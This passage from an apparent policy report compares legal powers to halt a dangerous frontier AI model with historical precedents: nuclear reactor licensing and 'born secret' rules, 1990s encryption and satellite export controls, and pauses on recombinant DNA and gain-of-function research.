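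Earlier drafts were stronger. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction.

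Under that bill, a judge would have asked only whether the risk from Heron was unreasonable, so no list of forbidden capabilities would have needed updating. But the developer would have had to guess in advance what a judge would consider unreasonable, with little science to go on. Newsom also objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

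New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90% and brought the law closer to SB 53. Lawmakers in both states were willing to let a court stop a model, but the governors were not. Congress may still override the remaining state provisions.

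### The United Kingdom and South Korea

Britain has no law on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers and can't block a release. Ministers have some older powers that could affect an AI company. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block or unwind a takeover, and in some cases the sale of an asset such as software, on security grounds. None of these powers would let a minister simply order Heron to be shut down.

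South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally demanding systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor safety incidents. The science ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. The fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any. A large foreign developer would therefore have more to fear from bad publicity or a dispute with the ministry than from the fine.

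### How the powers compare

The speeds in the table are rough estimates, since few of these powers have been tested on a frontier model.

| Regime | Who can stop a model | On what finding | How fast | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary route | The Commission | That a restriction or recall is necessary and appropriate | Months | EU courts |
| EU, urgent route | The Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | Days to weeks | EU courts, probably after the measure takes effect |
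| China, before release | The CAC and its provincial offices | The service has not passed its assessment or completed its filing | Immediate, since the company can't launch; approval takes months | Administrative review, then a court |
| China, after release | The CAC and other regulators | A serious or uncorrected violation | Hours to days | Administrative review, then a court |
| California, New York and Illinois | No official under the frontier AI laws | None | Not applicable | Companies can contest fines in court |
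| California's vetoed SB 1047 | A judge, at the attorney general's request | Among other violations, an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Days for a temporary order, months for a full case | A higher court |
| South Korea | The science ministry | A violation of the developer's legal duties | Weeks | Administrative appeal, then a court |
| United Kingdom | No official under an AI-specific law | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

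Governments can use most of these powers only if a company has broken a rule. This protects developers from arbitrary treatment, but it makes the powers poorly suited to Heron, whose developer may have done everything the law required. Only the EU's ordinary route and the unreasonable-risk standard in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would clearly let a government act on the danger alone. The Commission has yet to ask any developer for a recall.

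## What does nuclear regulation show about licensing and secrecy?

No company may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without approval from American regulators, who can also shut down a reactor that has become dangerous, even if its owner has broken no rule. Some nuclear ideas are also legally secret from the moment someone thinks of them. Mark and Scher use both the licensing and the secrecy as precedents for controlling AI.

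The United States began with a state monopoly on nuclear technology and opened it to private industry in stages. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the technology under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and allowed no private commercial use, according to a history by today's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1954 Congress replaced the act with one that allowed companies to own reactors under licence and ended the government's monopoly on technical data. The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel until 1964.

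Under the 1954 act, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. The NRC's *History* describes how difficult it was to protect the public without holding back a new industry. Congress separated the two jobs, and the NRC took over regulation in January 1975.

### Permission to build and permission to run

A company traditionally needs a construction permit to start building a reactor and an operating licence before it loads fuel. To get the permit, it submits a preliminary safety analysis covering the site, the main design features and the consequences of accidents such as a broken cooling pipe. For the operating licence, it must update the analysis to match the finished plant and add emergency plans, operating limits and evidence that it can run the plant competently.

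The applicant has to prove its case. For a new design, it must support its safety claims with some combination of calculations, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience. Under a rule the NRC finalised in October 2026, an applicant can also rely on an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Energy Department or the Pentagon.

The Tennessee Valley Authority's small reactor at Clinch River is a recent example. The NRC approved the site in 2019 and began reviewing the construction application in July 2025. Its staff finished their safety evaluation in June 2026, and the agency held a public hearing in August and granted the permit in September, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The authority still needs an operating licence.

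A company can spend billions of dollars on a nuclear plant before it learns whether it may operate it. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham plant in New York in 1984, but the local county refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The company received a full operating licence only in 1989, after it had agreed to close the plant. Shoreham cost about $6 billion and never ran commercially. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a combined licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines as permission to build a plant and, with certain conditions, to operate it.

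### Orders that take effect at once

The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a licence at any time. *§ 2.202 Orders*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), allows it to act on a violation or on "potentially hazardous conditions". The NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was wilful, but it has to state its reasons.

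The owner has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing. It can also ask a hearing officer to lift the order in the meantime, if it has evidence that the NRC acted on mere suspicion or in error. NRC staff must reply within five days and persuade the officer that they have adequate evidence. The officer can't pause the order while considering the request, and a decision to lift the order has no effect until the commissioners act on that decision.

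In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors in the eastern United States to shut down within 48 hours because a computer program had miscalculated how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake. No pipe had broken, and the owners could restart the reactors once engineers had redone the calculations and strengthened any weak supports. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if it approved a model and then found a fault in the test it had relied on.

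A later hearing can't always repair the harm done by an order that takes effect immediately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) recounts that in January 2006 the commission (NRC) barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years. The NRC accused him of misleading it about the plant's condition. A jury convicted him of related crimes, but in 2009 a licensing board found that the NRC had not proved deliberate misconduct under its own rule and threw out the ban. Geisen had by then served more than three years of it. NRC rules call for a speedy hearing on an immediate order but allow delays for good cause.

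Even so, reactor owners have better protection than Anthropic, which had no comparable right to a quick hearing on the evidence behind the June order.

### Did changing rules make reactors unaffordable?

American reactors became far more expensive to build from the late 1960s. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports a rise from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 at the peak, based on data compiled by Lovering and colleagues. For a 1,000-megawatt plant, that is a rise from about $1 billion to nearly $11 billion. Several other countries did not see the same increase, so the technology alone can't explain it.

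Many people blame higher construction costs on the rules that followed the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted. The NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for nearly a year, then required changes to control rooms, equipment and staff training. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment that caused a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation. But the paper studies how companies operated their plants, so it doesn't measure how much the new rules added to construction costs.

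The nuclear industry's decline began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though the accident may have made it worse. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office found that plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice their original estimates on average, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost nearly four times as much as planned. Growth in electricity demand also slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

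*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) uses five decades of American data to examine which parts of a plant became more expensive and why. Plants begun after 1970 went over budget by an average of 241 per cent. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

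These figures don't show exactly what share of the costs came from regulation. If an inspector makes a builder tear out a pipe and weld it again, much of the expense appears in the accounts as labour and supervision. The Cato Institute likewise finds it hard to separate the effect of regulation from that of poor management and design decisions. It reports that, in the worst cases, new standards forced builders to redo large amounts of work halfway through construction.

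Delay made a plant more expensive even if its design stayed the same. A utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 10 per cent would pay about $200 million in interest for each extra year. Cohen (1979) analysed licensing cases since 1966 and found that formal challenges by outside groups had a major effect on the cost of plants, but not through direct technical changes. Time lost in the proceedings is one likely explanation, though utilities may also have spent more in advance to avoid a challenge.

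Some supporters of nuclear power instead blame high construction costs on the variety of American designs. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* rejects that explanation and argues that regulation is the main cause. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found evidence against the design explanation. Later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, according to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S*. But the same researchers found that regulation was only one of many causes.

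Regulation also brought benefits that don't appear in construction budgets. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned cables that operators needed to control safety systems, and the NRC responded with stricter fire rules. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear effect on public health. The accident might have been much worse without that building, although this doesn't justify every rule the NRC added afterwards.

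It is harder to tell whether licensing won public consent. Public hearings gave opponents a lawful way to object, and most American reactors kept running after Three Mile Island. But years of proceedings did not persuade Long Island residents to accept the Shoreham plant, and some opponents used hearings mainly to delay plants they would never have accepted.

The evidence against changing requirements during construction is stronger than the evidence against licensing itself. In 1985, the NRC adopted a rule on "backfits", changes it requires to plants it has already approved. It must usually show that a change would make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. But it cannot reject a change because of cost if the plant would not be adequately safe without it.

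### Faster decisions since 2024

Congress and the president have tried to speed up the NRC. In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress instructed it to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), issued in May, goes further. It calls for final decisions within 18 months on new reactors and within a year on extending the operation of existing ones. It also directs the NRC to set a high bar for requiring design changes once construction is under way.

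The NRC has adopted these time limits for its staff's final safety evaluations, but it counts from when it accepts an application for review, whereas the president wanted to count from the first required step. As of 1 December 2026, the NRC was still leaving fixed deadlines for its final decisions to a future rule, although the president's deadline for completing the new rules had passed on 23 November.

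The NRC bills by the hour for its reviews and has also capped the fees, so a slow review can cost the agency money. But the applicant still can't build without a permit.

A rule finalised in October 2026 will also shorten hearings on opponents' objections. Most should take about a year and the simplest about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start once the NRC admits an objection, rather than after its staff finish their technical review.

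The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is already approving projects faster. Its Clinch River review took 14 months, four fewer than planned, and it extended the Robinson plant's licence in under a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs*. In November 2026, the agency issued a construction permit for four reactors in Texas, its first for a high-temperature gas-cooled design in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). It will take years to find out whether the builders can finish these plants on budget.

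The reforms also create some uncertainty. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the NRC had planned 21 proposed rules and six more final ones. A company planning a reactor that year had to guess which would apply. Looser rules are unlikely to force anyone to rebuild a plant, but another administration could tighten them again.

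### Ideas that are born secret

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists rather than officials. In 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got their own measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it. Mark and Scher cite a history of classification that suggests the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

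In 1946 Congress made secrecy compulsory for "Restricted Data", which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of nuclear material for them. Restricted Data is secret from the start, or "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out at home, whereas most government secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them. In 1954 Congress made it easier to share and declassify information for civilian nuclear power.

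The main court test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had never had access to classified documents, pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. The magazine sent material to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that the material contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the article, but the editors refused.

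In *United States v. Progressive*, the government asked a court to stop the magazine from publishing the technical parts of Morland's article, especially his account of how radiation from one nuclear explosion compresses a separate store of fusion fuel. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article temporarily on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would damage press freedom, but mistakenly refusing to impose one could contribute to nuclear war.

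The magazine appealed. Meanwhile, a researcher found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified them by mistake. On 16 September, another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, explained much of the same design. The government abandoned its case the next day, and the appeals court dismissed it without ruling on whether the injunction was constitutional. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

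The injunction delayed Morland's article by about six months but couldn't stop other people from reaching the same conclusions. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can suppress nuclear information that a private person worked out independently. A born-secret rule for AI research would therefore rest on an untested precedent and face the free speech limits on any advance ban on publication.

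### How far the comparison holds

Reactor licensing fits large training runs better than it fits finished models. Few companies can assemble enough chips for the largest runs, and a data centre, like a reactor, stays in one place where inspectors can visit it. Mark and Scher compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.

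The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb is fairly stable, and international inspectors use 8 kilograms of plutonium as a rough threshold. But the computing needed for a given AI capability falls by at least two-thirds every year, according to the estimates Barnett cites. An AI regulator that lowered its threshold to keep up would end up supervising many more companies.

A model's weights can spread as easily as Morland's article, since one copy can supply everyone. But Hansen could work out the bomb's design by reading and thinking, while a rival developer has to steal the weights or train its own model on scarce chips. Secrecy might therefore protect unpublished weights better than it protects the research behind them, which other scientists may soon discover for themselves.

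Speed is a bigger problem. An 18-month review is short compared with the 60 years a reactor may run. But if the best closed AI models are less than a year ahead of those with published weights, anyone might be able to download a comparable model before a review that long ended. An AI regulator would also need to update its tests often. Mark and Scher calculate that federal paperwork rules alone could delay each change to the regulator's standard questions for developers by more than six months, and they want Congress to grant an exemption.

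A reactor designer can also calculate much about an accident before construction begins, whereas an AI developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it. A permit to train could reasonably cover security, the size of the run and the testing plan, but much of the safety decision would have to wait until release. The developer would then be paying for a model it might not be allowed to use, as the Long Island Lighting Company did with its Shoreham plant. It would have more options than the utility, which could not move its plant, because it could add safeguards or retrain the model.

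## What did export controls on encryption and satellites achieve, and what did they cost?

The United States tried to limit the spread of encryption software and satellites with export controls, the kind of law it later used on Anthropic's models. The controls slowed some foreign customers for several years, but they also weakened products that Americans used and gave foreign companies a reason to compete. The government eventually relaxed both sets of controls.

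### Encryption as a weapon of war

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. American intelligence agencies rely on reading foreign communications, so they wanted to keep good encryption from spreading. Until the 1990s the State Department controlled its export through the US Munitions List, which also covers missiles and warships.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) assesses this policy in detail. The 13 of its 16 committee members who had security clearances concluded that the public could debate the policy without seeing classified material.

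*Export Controls*, a chapter of that 1996 National Research Council study, explains why the choice of list mattered. The State Department could take as long as it liked over a munitions licence and refuse it on very general grounds, and no court could review the refusal. The Commerce Department, which handled dual-use goods, had 120 days to decide, needed a specific reason to refuse, and had to consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent.

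Under a 1992 agreement with software publishers, the government let mass-market programs move to the Commerce list if their keys were only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to find a 40-bit key in eight days, and a few months later a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single $83,000 computer. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key, then the American commercial standard, takes 65,536 times as long to find. The committee could find no technical reason for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

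No law limited the encryption that Americans could use at home. But software companies made about half their sales abroad, and many preferred to sell one version everywhere. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser in American shops but only a weak one for download, because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans downloaded the weak version. The FBI, which had its own reasons to dislike encryption, told the committee that export controls might have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States.

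### How well did the encryption controls work?

Security officials told the National Research Council that the controls had succeeded, since much of the foreign traffic they intercepted was still unencrypted. Critics pointed to a survey that found 1,181 encryption products around the world by March 1996. The council's committee saw merit in both arguments. Most of the foreign products were separate programs that users had to install and run, and some were badly designed. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Because most people use whatever comes with their word processor or email program, holding back American software slowed adoption.

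The committee was less sure how much of the delay the controls had caused. Few Americans used encryption either, so many foreigners might not have used it even without the controls. Major foreign powers built their own systems, and American export rules could not stop them. The controls worked best against smaller governments and ordinary organisations, which were not always the most important targets. The controls also gave the NSA a detailed view of new products, because companies had to explain their designs to get a licence.

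Estimates of the cost varied widely. The committee put the affected market at a few hundred million dollars a year at least, but the highest plausible figure was more than 100 times the lowest. One difficulty was deciding what counted as a lost sale. A foreign customer might avoid American suppliers because of the licensing rules without ever telling them. Another might buy a program mainly for its other features, making it unclear whether to count the price of the whole program or only the value of its encryption.

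Licensing statistics were misleading too. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies replied that they spent much longer negotiating changes before they applied, and that they didn't apply at all if officials had warned them to expect a refusal. Some would criticise the system only in confidence, because they feared unfavourable treatment the next time they needed a licence. The approval rate of an AI approval system would probably be misleading for the same reasons.

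Licences could also depend on matters unrelated to encryption. An American bank wanted to send encryption to its own branch in China, but the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss company got the contract.

The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. It expected strong encryption to spread eventually and thought the remaining controls would give intelligence agencies time to adapt.

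### From Zimmermann to the open market

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, where foreigners could download it. By 1993 Zimmermann was under criminal investigation for possible export violations. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

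The National Research Council explained the government's concern sympathetically, saying that two copies of PGP abroad would not threaten national security but 20 million might. The export rules did not distinguish between the two cases, so officials had to treat even the first copy as a threat. By the time they investigated Zimmermann, they could no longer recall the program.

It was unclear what counted as an export. Suppose an American put a program on an American server and a German downloaded it. The committee could find no formal document establishing which of them had exported it. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that one acceptable precaution was to keep the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes. The letter protected only its recipient. Companies that relied on Commerce's old advice about cloud computing were in a similar position in June 2026.

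President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996, but Commerce wrote special rules that withheld many of the usual benefits of its list. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), exporters could not rely on the normal exceptions for software that was already public or available from foreign sources. Officials had to decide on a licence application within 90days, but there was no deadline if they referred it to the president. Courts still could not review a refusal.

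For two years Commerce also let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain users' keys. As with Anthropic's promises about future models, officials used permission for one product to influence the design of later ones. Few customers wanted key recovery, and the plan failed.

The 56-bit limit also soon became outdated. In 1996 the National Research Council recommended making products with 56-bit encryption easy to export. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

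In January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted most of the controls. Companies could sell mass-market products with keys of any length in most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Sales to embargoed countries remained illegal.

### Two court cases about source code

By then the government was also defending the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a munitions licence.

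In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. The licensing rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the judges called "boundless discretion". Because of this discretion and the lack of deadlines and court review, the majority found the rules an unconstitutional prior restraint. It expressed no view on machine-readable object code.

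*Bernstein* is no longer binding, though lawyers can still cite its reasoning. The court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Commerce then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without ruling again on free speech.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it applied a more lenient test than the one for prior restraints. Under this test, the government can restrict code because of what it does if it shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly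 reduce it. The judges did not decide whether the encryption rules met this test, because Commerce had just changed them.

Junger's victory has since become less useful outside those four states. In February 2026 the Third Circuit considered computer files for printing guns in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The *Junger* judges had compared source code to a musical score, which few people can read but musicians use to communicate. The Third Circuit rejected the comparison because code, unlike a score, can have a purely practical use. The court requires a publisher to show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Defense Distributed (2026), which lost the case, asked the Supreme Court in August to resolve what it called a split between the appeals courts.

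The encryption cases offer only limited support to a developer who wants to publish model weights, because people can't read weights and neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* concerned files of that kind.

### Weak keys left in the system

The 1990s rules caused new security problems 15 years after the government had relaxed them. Products qualified for easier export only if they used keys of 512 bits or fewer in the most common methods for setting up a secure connection. Keys of that length are weak for this purpose, because these methods need much longer keys than encrypting the data does. Engineers built this "export-grade" option into web browsers and servers, and many servers still supported it in 2015.

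In 2015, researchers found two ways to exploit export-grade encryption. FREAK, which became public in March, affected a method called RSA (Bassill, 2015), and Logjam affected another called Diffie-Hellman. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network, for example, could secretly change a browser's request so that the server offered a weak export-grade key. The browser would accept the key, and the attacker could then break it and read the traffic.

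Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* how easy the Logjam attack had become. Most servers that still supported the export option used the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations for that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

The export rules were only one cause. Engineers could have removed the weak option at any time after 2000, and a flaw in how browsers and servers agreed on keys let attackers select it. But companies had added the option to satisfy the government, so a control aimed at foreigners exposed Americans to attack long after it had stopped serving any intelligence purpose.

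### Satellites on the Munitions List

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed shortly after launch. Engineers from Loral and another American company, Hughes, advised the Chinese on what had gone wrong. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox later found that such advice could make Chinese missiles more reliable, because space rockets and long-range missiles share much of their technology.

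Congress responded by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the Munitions List, effective March 1999. The change covered ordinary parts as well as sensitive technology, and sales to allies as well as to China. Congress also took away the president's power to move satellites back.

The control achieved its narrowest aim. American companies stopped launching their satellites on Chinese rockets, which ended the contacts that had worried the Cox committee, and China lost most of its foreign launch business for several years. But in 2005 a Chinese rocket launched a satellite that a European manufacturer had sold as free of controlled American parts. China also began exporting satellites, to Nigeria and Venezuela. Despite the manufacturer's claim, American investigators later traced some of the European product's parts to a US supplier, and the manufacturer stopped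 offering it in 2013.

According to an often-quoted industry estimate, American companies' share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83 per cent before the change to about 50 per cent in the following years. The size of the fall depends on whether share is measured by orders or revenue, and whether satellites bought by governments are included.

Two official surveys tried to measure the lost sales. In one published in 2007 by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, about 200 companies and business units attributed roughly $2.4 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to the munitions rules, or about $600 million a year. For a 2014 report, the Commerce Department used its power under the Defense Production Act to require answers from some 3,800 organisations. The estimate for 2009 to 2012 was about $1 billion to $2 billion, or $250 million to $500 million a year.

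Both surveys relied on companies' estimates of their own losses. Many of those companies wanted looser rules, which gave them a motive to blame export controls for contracts they would have lost on price. The estimates could also be too low, because companies could not count customers who never approached them. Neither survey could show what would have happened without the change.

The fall in market share has other plausible causes. The collapse of the telecommunications boom in 2001 reduced demand, European manufacturers had merged and improved their products, and some governments preferred to buy from their own companies. Operators ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change the percentages considerably. American companies very probably lost some sales because of the controls, but the 33-point fall does not measure the controls'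 effect.

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments completed a risk assessment that Congress had requested. They concluded that most communications satellites, less capable imaging satellites and many components did not need munitions controls to protect national security. Congress gave the president back the power to move these items from the munitions list to the Commerce list, and most moved in November 2014. The ban on exports to China remained in place.

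Officials had too much discretion under the encryption rules but too little under the satellite law. Because Congress had set the munitions category by statute, officials had to keep treating ordinary components as munitions even when they thought them harmless, and this took 15 years to undo.

### When can a control on know-how last?

**The number of suppliers** matters because a government can restrict only the companies within its reach. The encryption controls worked at all mainly because a few American companies dominated mass-market software in the 1990s. Hosted frontier models also come from a few companies, but more companies can supply a worrying ability if it doesn't require the best model. Anthropic's tests suggested this was true of the exploit behind the June order. A downloadable model has many suppliers soon after release, because everyone with a copy can share it.

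Foreign substitutes for American satellites took about six years to reach China. Foreign programmers could learn the mathematics of encryption from published papers, but they took much longer to match popular American software. The National Research Council concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. In AI, foreign substitutes seem to take less than a year to arrive, so restricting a hosted model would keep its abilities scarce only for months. Restricting a model already available for download would gain almost no time.

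**A clear technical limit** lets companies work out for themselves what they may sell. Encryption key length was easy to measure, but faster computers made each limit obsolete. The 2014 satellite rules used measures such as the size of an imaging satellite's telescope, which go out of date more slowly. The amount of computation used to train an AI model is as easy to measure as key length, but limits based on it go out of date at least as quickly. Testing a model for dangerous abilities would measure the risk more directly. For a hosted model, officials could test the whole service, including its filters, and retest it after an update. For a downloadable model, they would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, so more models would fail.

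**Allied agreement** was weak on both encryption and satellites. The National Research Council pointed out that a single country with loose rules could produce a software competitor. In December 1998, 33 countries agreed to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits, but the United States abandoned most of its own limits 13 months later. European governments never joined the American restrictions on satellites for China. Allies might help more with hosted AI, since they could require their own companies to block the same users. They are less likely to help if an American order cuts off their citizens too, as the June order did. Agreement among allies isn't enough to control downloadable models, because a Chinese laboratory can publish weights that anyone in an allied country can use.

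Hosted models meet these conditions better than downloadable ones, but not well enough for a control meant to last for years. A shorter control could still be worthwhile if the government knows how it will use the time. For example, repairing the software flaws that a new model can find might take weeks, so a lead of a few months would be enough.

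## What happened when governments paused risky biological research?

Since 1974, American scientists and officials have several times paused biological experiments whose dangers nobody could measure in advance. Scientists proposed the first pause themselves, and it ended within a year. The government's later pauses lasted much longer than planned. The government imposed them by withholding public money, so privately funded laboratories didn't have to observe them.

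### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut pieces of DNA from different organisms and join them, a technique called recombinant DNA. They often put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some worried that this could accidentally create a new epidemic disease. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that can copy itself, and the other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

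Berg's committee had no power to enforce its request. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at a meeting in 1973, before the request, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research.

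In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that would let most recombinant DNA research resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Work with harmless organisms needed only a basic laboratory, while work with infectious pathogens could require airlocks, special ventilation and protective clothing, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

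The guidelines at first applied only to researchers with NIH funding, though other federal agencies soon adopted them. Congress considered a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. The library's history says that regulators compelled private laboratories to follow them, but Johnson was writing while the guidelines were in force.

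NIH soon found the guidelines too strict but struggled to change them. Within six months, its director, Donald Fredrickson, thought they needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few infection experts, who knew that the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was unlikely to cause an epidemic. But NIH had included no procedure for revising the guidelines, and it had to deal with lawsuits, public hearings and a long environmental assessment. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson describes them as "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

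Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments that scientists now considered harmless and set out how NIH could make further changes. A year later NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. Two scientists wanted to make the remaining guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

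By then, years of *E. coli* experiments had produced no harmful effects. That record alone couldn't prove the precautions were unnecessary, since they might have prevented accidents, but it was consistent with what the infection experts had said about K-12. The moratorium delayed research by about seven months. Researchers probably lost more time to the guidelines that followed, because NIH could not relax them as quickly as the evidence changed.

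### The funding pause of 2014

The next dispute was over H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. In 2011, two teams of scientists submitted papers describing how they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

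In 2014, federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria instead of inactivated samples, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved viruses that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous, but they made officials doubt that even the best laboratories could handle such viruses safely.

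On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. Officials stopped work under government contracts but asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily, according to the U.S. Government (2014). The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

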